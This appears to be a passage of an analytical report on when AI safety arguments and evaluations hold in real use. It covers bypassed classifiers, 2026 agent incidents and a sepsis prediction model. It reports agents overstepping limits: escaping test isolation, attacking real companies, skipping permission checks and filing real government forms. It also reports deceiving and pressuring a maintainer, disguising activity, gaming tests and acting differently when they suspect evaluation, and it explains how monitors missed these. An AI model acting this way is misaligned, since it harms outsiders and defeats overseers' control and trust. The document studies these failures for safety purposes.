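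By the four questions used earlier, this is mainly a failed applicability condition, because the statement that turned out to be false was about who was using the models and which safeguards were on. The test of how to repair the argument leads to the same classification, since running the classifiers on the missing traffic makes the condition true again without repeating any of the jailbreak tests.

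The dosing chatbot company's assumption about children's questions might have been reasonable until people started using the service, but here the condition was false from the day the classifiers went live. Anthropic therefore can't say that its argument was sound until the world changed. The platforms were its own, so someone inside the company could have found the problem before February by asking for a list of everyone who could reach the models. In its published report, Anthropic listed eight routes by which an attacker might get sustained help but blacked out one of them for public safety, so outsiders could not have known that contractors were missing from the list until the company said so.

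The disclosure also provided evidence against the February conclusion. If Anthropic had learned only that some traffic bypassed the classifiers, it could have called its rating unsupported but not wrong. But it also learned that the vendors' screening was weak and that most contractors could ask whatever they liked, so it could judge that the rating had been too low. The claim to have made "a sufficiently strong case" was false whatever the true level of risk, because it was a claim about the argument, and the argument had a large gap.

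How much a gap matters depends on whether attackers know about it. The dosing company could weight its bounds by the share of questions of each kind because parents, unlike attackers, don't search for weak points to get harmful answers. Suppose classifiers stop 99 of every 100 attempts, but 1% of all attempts happen to come through a channel with no classifiers. About 2% of attempts then succeed, twice as many as if the classifiers covered every channel. If the attackers find out about the unprotected channel and all move to it, nearly every attempt succeeds. The company's test results are the same in both situations. As far as anyone knows, nobody outside Anthropic had found this gap, and that probably limited the risk more than the channel's small size did.

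### A safeguard and its record on one switch

When an ordinary fault makes a classifier block too little, the log still contains the doubtful cases it let through, and somebody can review them. The internal flag removed both the block and those records, so reviewers could not tell a platform where the classifiers were off from one where nobody had asked anything dangerous.

With logging off, the log would be empty whether or not anybody misused the platform. The probability of an empty log is 1 in both cases, so its weight under the formula for weighing evidence is zero, and another eleven months of empty logs would not have changed that.

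Ariane 5's active and backup units failed together for much the same reason. Engineers tend to count safeguards and monitoring as two layers of protection and multiply their chances of failure. If each fails independently one time in a hundred, both fail together one time in ten thousand. But if a single setting controls both, they fail together one time in a hundred, and the second layer adds no protection.

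Anthropic's other checks did not cover this gap. The test prompts sent to Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and Anthropic's own service could show that the classifiers behaved differently on one of those platforms, but not that a fourth route existed. Outside testers tried to defeat the classifiers through special accounts that had them switched on. The hired firms watched for leaked access keys, especially from organisations with exemptions, but the vendors were not listed among those organisations because nobody thought of them as exempt.

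Anthropic's safeguards report of May 2025 described a check that might have caught the problem, a second set of more powerful classifiers that would search for jailbreaks after the event. By February the company had "de-emphasized" this work because it hadn't proved actionable enough. The review it eventually carried out was much the same check, done once and eleven months late. That review was possible only because Anthropic had kept the raw transcripts, which the flag didn't control.

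Counting the classifier flags from the feedback platforms might also have revealed the problem, if someone had thought to do it. The count would have been zero, even though red-teamers on these platforms were paid to ask harmful questions and classifiers that were running should have flagged at least some of them.

### How far the clean review reassures

Anthropic's reassurance about the outcome is fairly convincing. The review covered everything the contractors wrote, and it flagged hundreds of red-teaming transcripts, which shows that it could detect harmful content. People then read every flagged transcript that had no obvious explanation. If anyone had used the platforms openly, week after week, to plan an attack, the review would probably have found it.

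The review could have missed something less obvious. Staff read only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts, and by the rule of three, finding no problems in a sample of that size is consistent with problems in up to about a tenth of the group. These transcripts are also the hardest to judge, because red-teamers are supposed to ask harmful questions and staff can't tell from a transcript why someone asked.

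The point about short conversations is weaker than it sounds, because each person had about 2,700 exchanges on average and someone could build up sustained help from many short conversations. Anthropic has used similar reasoning. As rud.is explains, the company wants to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days partly because someone developing a biological weapon may never make a single request that looks harmful, only a series of requests that form a pattern over time. A review that judged transcripts one by one could miss such a pattern unless it also grouped them by person. Mowshowitz also doubts the underlying assumption, arguing that an attacker might be stuck on only one or two steps and that a single exchange could be enough to get past them. Anthropic had conceded in February that it had no confident view on this.

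The February argument was that the safeguards would stop an attacker. Even a perfect review would not restore it, because the review supports only the claim that no attacker came, which has more to do with the contractors than with the safeguards. If the review would have caught any attempt, then by the rule of three, finding none among 50,000 people suggests that fewer than about one contractor in 17,000 would try. People who want to build a biological weapon are surely much rarer than that, so a clean result was likely whether the classifiers were on or off. Similarly, the flight before the Lion Air crash landed safely because a third pilot happened to be in the cockpit.

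Anthropic's own correction also suggests that a clean review is not enough to repair the argument, since the company could otherwise have left the February rating at "very low".

### Other conditions that nobody has checked

Anthropic wrote in the August report that finding this gap made it more inclined to expect "other, similar issues unknown to us", according to The Next Web. Mowshowitz thinks these possible other issues are the right thing to worry about, more than the traffic itself. If someone told him they had bypassed the classifiers, he would think there was a good chance that their traffic had never passed through them, with no jailbreak involved.

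A small calculation shows why one discovery should affect confidence in conditions that have nothing to do with contractors. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 90% chance that a company checks its conditions carefully, so that only one in 200 is false, and a 10% chance that it is careless and one in 20 is false. At first, the chance that a given condition is false is just under 1%. Then the first condition that anyone examines turns out to be false. The outsider should now think the company is slightly more likely than not to be careless, and the chance that the next condition is false rises to nearly 3%. These numbers are invented, but the chance would rise with other plausible numbers too. A false condition is evidence about the people and procedures that were supposed to catch it, and the company relies on the same people and procedures to check its other conditions.

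The August report contains more faults that went unnoticed for a long time. Mowshowitz describes misconfigured filters that failed, for several generations of models, to keep certain transcripts out of Claude's training data. Separately, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused it to start more agents, which skipped permission checks and were not monitored. Anthropic found out when one of the agents deleted a large number of other jobs. The company believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but rud.is points out that it can't confirm this because there is no monitoring record.

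These faults tended to involve an old or internal setting, a part of the company's operations that customers never see, and a check that didn't extend that far, which suggests where to look for others. Anthropic has started to address some of these gaps. It says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, written after the incidents in cybersecurity tests, that it has extended its monitoring to most other internal uses of agents on its frontier models and is building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. The feedback platforms lacked a control of that kind in May 2025, when one flag could remove the classifiers from the work of 50,000 people without anyone having to approve it as an exemption.

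## Agent incidents of 2026: when test isolation failed

The contractors who used Claude without classifiers did no known harm. But between 21 July and 4 August 2026, three organisations reported that AI agents, models that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into real companies' systems or tried to deceive real people. These incidents, and the ones disclosed later, arose in testing, training and internal use, not in customer deployments. The people running the tests were relying on a safety argument that they may never have written down: they could tell a model with its safeguards off to attack a fictional target because it would not harm anything real.

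### The disclosures

OpenAI made the first disclosure on 21 July, reporting that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Willison (2026) explains that the models were looking for the solutions to the cybersecurity test they were taking. OpenAI published a full technical report on 26 August. According to a letter to Anthropic from the US congressman Casar (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in the report that an internal team had seen the models communicating without authorisation in late May but had not escalated it. OpenAI quarantined the research model at the centre of the incident and held back its largest planned training run while it checked its safeguards. It also paused some other training for two weeks (Nolan, 2026).

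The news prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that the review found three incidents across six runs. In each, Claude had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional organisation's computers, in an exercise run with an outside partner, Irregular. According to the prompt, there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

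Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with the same name and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the real company's data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic had so far contacted two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

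On 2 September Casar complained that Anthropic had not said whether these three incidents were the only ones. A week later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged, and found nothing else as severe. The scan did pick up all four known incidents, but four is a small sample. A scan that misses half of all incidents would still have a 1 in 16 chance of catching all four.

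The *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains that AISI had deliberately given agents internet access so they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure what the models could do. On 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour, then reviewed all 122 and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to put pressure on the project's maintainer, and when somebody challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting real-world harm.

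Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. That is about one run in five, but it isn't a rate to expect elsewhere because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

In October Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model meant to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August, none of which the department processed. In another test, in July, a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic didn't detect this until late September, so its scan of 481 million transcripts had either not covered that run or failed to flag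 it.

| Incident | Intended boundary | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, disclosed in July | No way out of the test environment | Models broke out |
| Anthropic, disclosed in July and September | No internet access | Somebody had left the connection open |
| AISI, disclosed in August | Internet access for downloading tools | The connection worked as planned, and agents used it against outsiders |
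| Anthropic's visa forms, disclosed in October | A practice copy of the form | The copy failed to load, and the model used the live site |

### The condition that failed

Anthropic itself wrote in July that testing models without their usual safeguards is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained". This is an applicability condition, because it concerns the setting in which the model runs, and the Irregular exercises failed it from the start. Anthropic later acknowledged that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment, when it needed several.

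The prompt made the error worse by telling Claude that it had no internet access. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment. If somebody misconfigures the network, an instruction still applies, but a claim becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as imaginary.

The other new rules for testers address the condition more directly. Test environments should have no internet access by default, and someone should verify this before every evaluation. Testers should also confirm that the exercise has a solution, since an agent that can't solve a task as intended often looks for another way. They should monitor runs live so they can stop any that go out of bounds. Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations while it introduced such measures, and it paused riskier training on unreleased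 models for several weeks.

AISI's network was set up as intended, so a configuration check would have found nothing wrong with the internet connection. AISI had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier generations of models, and it admits that it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. The judgement may still be right for the earlier models. It resembles the one-year buffer in Buhl and colleagues' safety case sketch, except that AISI had set no date or capability level at which the judgement would expire. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation.

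### The premise about the models

An open connection doesn't explain why a model would attack strangers through it. Anthropic first explained the attacks as an understandable mistake. Claude had been told that everything was simulated, and it repeatedly wrote this in its reasoning. Anthropic therefore called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software that runs the test).

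In September the company withdrew that reading, saying it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written. Anthropic now faults the models for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and for recklessness, in which it keeps trying to solve its task even when this could cause harm.

The best evidence for this comes from resampling experiments, in which researchers restarted a model from a chosen point in the transcript, changed the evidence it saw and checked whether it acted differently. Clearer signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm but made little difference to what it did, and only unambiguous proof stopped it. Mistaking the internet for a simulation was therefore probably not its only reason for attacking. Anthropic also showed individual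 outputs from the run to fresh copies of Mythos 5 without the preceding context, and these copies were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

The other models behaved differently. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It went ahead much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model had seemed encouraging in July because it was the newest of the three and had stopped by itself, but it carried on in most of the resampled runs. Anthropic's "cautious optimism" at the time had therefore rested partly on one atypical run.

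These results weaken a premise of many safety arguments, that a model's training will keep it from seriously harming outsiders just to finish a task. But Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that Claude had pursued a goal of its own, coordinated with other agents or hidden evidence. In the AISI runs, however, one agent disguised its earlier activity and another offered to collaborate with other agents. AISI says it can't yet be certain when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

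The cause of the faults is also unknown. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that it could pass by cheating, and in simulations that model attacked outside systems to a greater degree than the company's released models did. This suggests that flawed training tasks can produce such behaviour. But when Anthropic examined its actual training, it found no single root cause and no increase in biased reasoning as training went on.

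### Faulty environments or faulty models?

In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, an article for the legal website Lawfare, Thallam (2026) blames faulty testing environments at OpenAI and Anthropic, not models outsmarting their developers. He says years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented these faults. Anthropic blames both operational security and alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend.

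Thallam and Anthropic agree more about prevention than it appears, since both believe that Anthropic's four incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Thallam's explanation fits the other incidents less well, because OpenAI's models broke through a boundary and AISI's agents had permission to be online. He could reply that ordinary security practice would have contained OpenAI's models and kept AISI's agents off most of the internet.

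But knowing what would have prevented an incident doesn't settle what to conclude from it. If the Irregular environments had been sealed, Mythos 5 would have harmed nobody, and Anthropic would have known less about how it behaves. Sealing them now makes the isolation condition true again, so the company can keep running these tests. But it doesn't restore the premise about the models, and that premise also supports arguments about settings where the work requires a connection.

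The resampling results favour Anthropic's position over Thallam's. If the environment were the whole explanation, the three models should have responded similarly when researchers corrected the false impression it had given them, but they did not. Anthropic was testing its own models, but the results were unfavourable to the company, and it gave up a more comfortable explanation because of them.

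US federal guidance published in October also treats the model as part of the problem. Hoefer explains that the guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent does something significant that nobody asked for and so undermines the limits or oversight its operator set. This includes incidents that affect nobody outside the company. The visa applications fit this definition well. The Irregular incidents fit it less well, because Claude was prompted to attack and given no limits on where it could look.

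### What the incidents show about models in use

Anthropic's customers normally get its models with safeguards that these tests had switched off. The company replayed the incidents and found that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three main ones, while those in Claude Code, its programming tool, would have blocked two of the three. A week before these results appeared, Casar objected that nobody outside Anthropic could evaluate such assurances while it withheld the logs. The company has since released the Mythos 5 transcript, but not the others. The assurance also depends on the classifiers running, and they were not running on the feedback platforms. Some outside partners also routinely use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards.

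The tested models are the same ones people use, so their behaviour in the tests is relevant to real use. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. They did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which in this case was true, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these figures to real use.

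Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The visa form incident casts some doubt on this. Filling in a form is routine office work, yet the model worked around an obstacle and acted on a live system when it should have stopped. The harm was slight, but the task was much closer to what customers ask for than any hacking exercise is.

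### The misalignment argument, claim by claim

One kind of safety argument covers a developer's internal use of its models as a deployment. The misalignment section of Anthropic's August Risk Report is about the risk that a model uses its access within an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in ways that could lead to catastrophe. The argument is mostly about Anthropic's own use of its models.

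Anthropic divides misalignment into the kinds it knows about and the kinds it doesn't, and divides the unknown kinds into pervasive misalignment, which would appear across most situations, and context-dependent misalignment, which would appear only in some. For each kind, it considers how likely the misalignment is to exist, how much harm it would do if unchecked, and how likely it is to go unchecked. The right-hand column below is inferred from the published accounts of the incidents.

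| Claim in the August argument | How the incidents bear on it |
|---|---|
| 1. Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately | Somewhat weakened: an agent in the AISI tests disguised its activity |
| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low | Weakened most directly: Anthropic had seen both faults before, in milder forms |
| 3. Unknown severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Slightly weakened: tests before release missed how severe the known faults were |
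| 4. Expected harm from unknown severe context-dependent misalignment is low | Weakened: the behaviour appeared in a situation that Anthropic had never tested |
| 5. Safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Weakened: incidents went unnoticed for months |
| 6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent catastrophic harm from unknown pervasive misalignment | Weakened for the same reason |
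| 7. The eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic considered are sufficient | Little affected: attacks on unrelated companies are not among the eight, but these were far from catastrophic |
| 8. Risk from misalignment that somebody engineers deliberately is low | Not affected |

Claim 5 assumes that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, that some of them would fall where Anthropic is watching, and that staff would notice at least one and act. Opus 4.7 did make several attempts, attacking the same company in four separate runs, but nobody noticed until the July review. Anthropic had extended its monitoring to many internal uses of agents, and now says this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. The reasoning may still hold where the monitoring runs, so this part of the failure adds another condition on where the claim applies.

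Claims 2 and 5 are also less independent than they look. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. The same biased reasoning that helped the model justify the attack would have hidden it from the monitor. One fault therefore weakens two protections, as with the flag that switched off both blocking and logging.

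Anthropic raised its overall rating for misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August because of the incidents in cybersecurity tests, while noting that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". The change seems to reflect a loss of confidence in the argument more than a discovery that catastrophe was close. When the report appeared on 14 August, covering the period up to 15 July, Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts of the AISI incident, announced the fourth incident, or withdrawn its view that the failure was mainly operational. "Low" may still be the right rating, but Anthropic chose it before much of the evidence against Claims 2 and 5 was available.

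### METR's reviews

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's risk report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions during that process. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, presents METR's verdict as a challenge to the risk report's methodology.

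Reviewers who have only the report can judge whether its claims follow from the evidence, but they can't check whether the evidence is complete or whether the monitoring runs where Anthropic says it does. They would be unlikely to discover an open internet connection in a test environment, for example.

METR had much more access for a second review, of the section on AI systems automating AI research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, draws on extensive non-public data. METR agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This verdict can't replace one on misalignment, which is a different threat.

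The incidents are the subject of separate investigations. OpenAI had published a METR review of its incident by early September, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Anthropic then signed an agreement giving METR an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. While assembling transcripts for METR in August, Anthropic's staff had found the runs that the July search missed, including the fourth incident.

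## Field comparisons and experiments: do test results carry over to use?

METR will see transcripts from outside the period of Anthropic's incidents, which may show how the models behave when nothing has gone wrong. Finding out whether test results carry over to ordinary use requires measuring a system in both settings. Hospitals are good places to do this because they record in detail what their software predicted and what then happened to the patient.

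### A sepsis model that followed the doctors

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and patients do better if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large American supplier of medical records software, released a model that recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of such a model by its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

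*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model against records of 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. The model's AUC was 0.63. It missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, although it raised alerts in 18% of all stays. Only 183 of its 6,971 alerts concerned patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Staff therefore had to deal with about 38 alerts for each patient an alert might have helped.

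In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the tool's lower-than-claimed accuracy to how Epic had defined sepsis, an explanation that doesn't depend on Michigan's patients differing from the ones Epic had studied. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. In effect, it had trained the model to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the federal one and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted.

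A later study of 77,000 adults at the same hospital supports this explanation. The researchers kept the model the same and changed only which of its predictions they counted, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) and Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles*.

| Predictions counted | AUC |
|---|---|
| All predictions during the stay | 0.87 |
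| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
| Only those before anyone ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

Doctors order a blood culture when they suspect an infection, and the model did barely better than chance before they ordered one. The researchers think the records it relied on may already have reflected the doctors' suspicions.

Under the four questions used earlier, this is mainly a fallacy. Singh said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis and its timing. The figures could therefore be accurate without showing that the model gave early warning, and a reviewer who knew the definition could have pointed this out before any hospital switched the model on. A bigger sample wouldn't have helped. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic had developed the model on 405,000 patient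 encounters.

Epic disputed the 2021 study and responded to the later one by pointing to hospitals with different workflows that had reported better patient outcomes. The alerts may have helped there, since an alert could prompt busy staff to look at a patient again even if it is based on nothing they don't already know. But an AUC can't show this, because it measures how well the model ranks patients by risk, not whether its alerts improve outcomes.

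### Switching the model off in the pandemic

In April 2020, between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the University of Michigan paused the model's alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. In *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues give this as an extreme example of dataset shift, a mismatch between the data used to develop a system and the data it receives in use. They write that the pandemic changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. On a ward full of COVID-19 patients, a fever was much weaker evidence of a bacterial infection.

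This looks like a failed applicability condition, because the hospital's patients changed while the model stayed the same. But such a change defeats the original evidence only if the condition differs between the test and the use, and the difference changes the system's behavior in a way that matters to the claim.

Nobody doubted the first at Michigan, but the second is less certain than the letter suggests. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. Alerts rose 43%, from 953 to 1,363 a day, while the number of patients fell 35%. The share of patients who set off an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

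An accurate model would also have raised more alerts, because the patients were sicker. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and more than a quarter of the COVID-19 patients admitted in the first wave needed intensive care or died. Wong, Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the model's accuracy, so we can't tell from their figures how many of the extra alerts were false.

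When only the first step is established, the right response is to test again. The dosing company was in this position after its engineer read the logs. The statistical bound had loosened, but the old test might still have turned out to be a good guide. The second step isn't enough by itself either. For example, an experiment showing that a chatbot gives bad advice in Latin matters little if nobody uses the service in Latin.

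Michigan's decision to pause the alerts was still reasonable. Even accurate alerts would have directed staff to procedures designed for bacterial sepsis. Those procedures might not have suited COVID-19 patients, and the nurses had little time to check.

### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a redesigned sepsis model that each hospital can fine-tune on its own past patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the model on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. To compare the health systems, the researchers set the alert threshold at each one so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

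| Health system | AUC | Threshold score | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 39% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 44% |
| Emory (Atlanta) | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 72% |
| MetroHealth (Cleveland) | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 60% |

Epic's own tests had given an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the developer's result carried over fairly well, but the threshold did not. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, the model would have missed more than the 40% of cases it was set to miss.

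The AUC also covers only some patients. The model can't give reliable scores in the first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who met the sepsis criteria before one was available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. A quick blood count is an applicability condition for this model, and whether a hospital meets it depends on how fast its laboratory works.

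It is hard to say why the model did better at some hospitals. Emory and MetroHealth saw more sepsis that had started before the patient arrived, which may be easier to predict. But the four systems also differed in how ill their patients were, how long patients stayed and how local staff had fine-tuned the model, and four sites are too few to separate these possible causes. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary on medical AI, acknowledges a similar problem in comparing Epic's first model with a more successful one from Johns Hopkins. The two differed in their training data, their definition of sepsis, the hospitals that used them and the support those hospitals gave.

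Software in use can also affect the records that researchers judge it by. In the 2026 study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, which would make the alert look correct. The researchers found no change in the rate of sepsis after the hospitals introduced the new version. This is some reassurance, but all four hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version.

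Even with the same patients and model, the result depends on what researchers count. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, studied the second version in 31,951 hospital stays. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began. When they counted every prediction separately, the AUC was 0.62, and the share of positive predictions that were right fell from 14.5% to 4%. The lower figures are closer to how people use the model, because a nurse has to decide what to do about an alert without knowing whether its score will be the patient's highest.

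### Long conversations

The dosing company tested its chatbot with 10,000 separate questions, but a worried parent may talk to it for an hour. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

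OpenAI in effect conceded both that people have long conversations and that its models behave worse in them. A company has little reason to invent such a weakness, so the statement is credible. But OpenAI gave no figures, so outsiders could not tell how long a conversation had to be before the answers got worse, or how much worse they became.

OpenAI later said that an updated model was more than 95% reliable even in longer and more challenging conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In May 2026, OpenAI announced further changes in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*, meant to help ChatGPT notice risks that emerge gradually.

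The 95% figure is encouraging, but showing that length no longer matters would require a comparison with short conversations of the same difficulty. If the model were 99% reliable in short conversations and 95% reliable in long ones, failures would still be five times as common in the long ones. Converting the figure into a failure rate for ordinary use would also require knowing how the test conversations compare with real ones.

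Real logs can't easily supply the missing comparison. People who talk to a chatbot for hours about their distress may be in more trouble than people who leave after two messages, so a higher failure rate in long conversations could come from harder cases. An experimenter can avoid this problem by putting the same final message after a short or a long lead-in, chosen at random. Any difference in the answers is then due to the lead-in. But testers have to write the lead-ins, which may be nothing like what a person in a crisis would write.

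### Changes to a model after its evaluation

Developers or customers may fine-tune a model after it has been tested. Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can weaken a model's safety training even when nobody intends it. They took models trained to refuse harmful requests and trained them a little further on ordinary instructions and answers. The models then complied with harmful requests more often. Because the models and requests were the same before and after, the extra training is the likely cause.

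This establishes the second step for the models tested. Whether the first step holds depends on the deployment. Fine-tuning isn't a concern for a company that buys access to a model and leaves it unchanged, but a company that trains the model on its own customer emails should repeat the safety tests, however harmless the emails are.

Updates can also make a model safer, which makes the old test results too pessimistic. The Decoder reports that one update raised ChatGPT's compliance with OpenAI's standards on emotional dependence from 50% to 97%, and on suicide from 77% to 91%. A safety case that relied on the earlier results would have been out of date.

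Oxford AIGI's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers future models that learn continuously from their users. Developers now usually fix a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, before testing and releasing it, so the test stays relevant until the next update. A model that kept learning would drift from the version that passed. In one of the essay's examples, users of a coding assistant occasionally object when it refuses a request, and those who do usually have a legitimate reason. If the assistant learns from what satisfies them, it may gradually refuse less, even though no one has attacked it.

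The essay contains no measurements, and by its own account frontier models don't yet learn this way on a large scale, so the first step is still hypothetical. The 2023 experiments make the second step more plausible, because ordinary training weakened refusals in them too.

### When a model thinks it is being tested

Apollo Research (2026), a company that evaluates AI models, warns that a system able both to deceive and to recognise tests could look harmless during evaluation and act differently after release. In its August argument, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as "low" but acknowledged, among other limitations, that models' awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

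AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites earlier AISI figures showing that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 disclosed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so researchers who only read what a model writes could miss most of it.

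The 96% figure alone doesn't establish the first step, that the condition differs between tests and use. Someone would also have to measure how often the same model suspects a test during real work. If it did so in 90% of real tasks, tests and use would hardly differ in this respect and a test could be a good guide, but at 5% they would differ greatly.

For the second step, researchers have to change what the model believes and see how it behaves. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about Apollo Research's work, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding that awareness reduced such behaviour. If that holds generally, a model will look safer than it is when it recognises a test.

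A small experiment in November 2026 measured a similar effect. For *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a researcher writing as peralice gave Claude models a task with an obvious way to cheat. In some runs, the prompt began with an extra sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark.

| Model | Cheating rate without the sentence | Cheating rate with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
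| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheated about a fifth as often when given a sentence about the benchmark, while Fable 5.1's cheating rate hardly changed. A developer who had shown that the sentence made little difference to 5.1 could not have relied on that result for 5.2. An update can therefore change how a model responds to a condition as well as how it behaves on average.

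The author did the work in a couple of days, calls it very tentative, and later withdrew the post's original title, which had called the model paranoid. The sentence may have convinced the model that it was in a test, or it may have reminded the model that its conduct mattered. Nobody knows which figure is closer to real use. The model may also have suspected a test in the runs without the sentence, in which case even 34% could be too low for a task of this kind.

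Another of the author's results suggests that Fable 5.2's good scores don't carry over well. It cheated in only about 10% of runs across a set of such traps, against about 30% for the next best model, Claude Opus 5.5. But it exploited an accidental flaw in the scoring of a more ordinary programming task.

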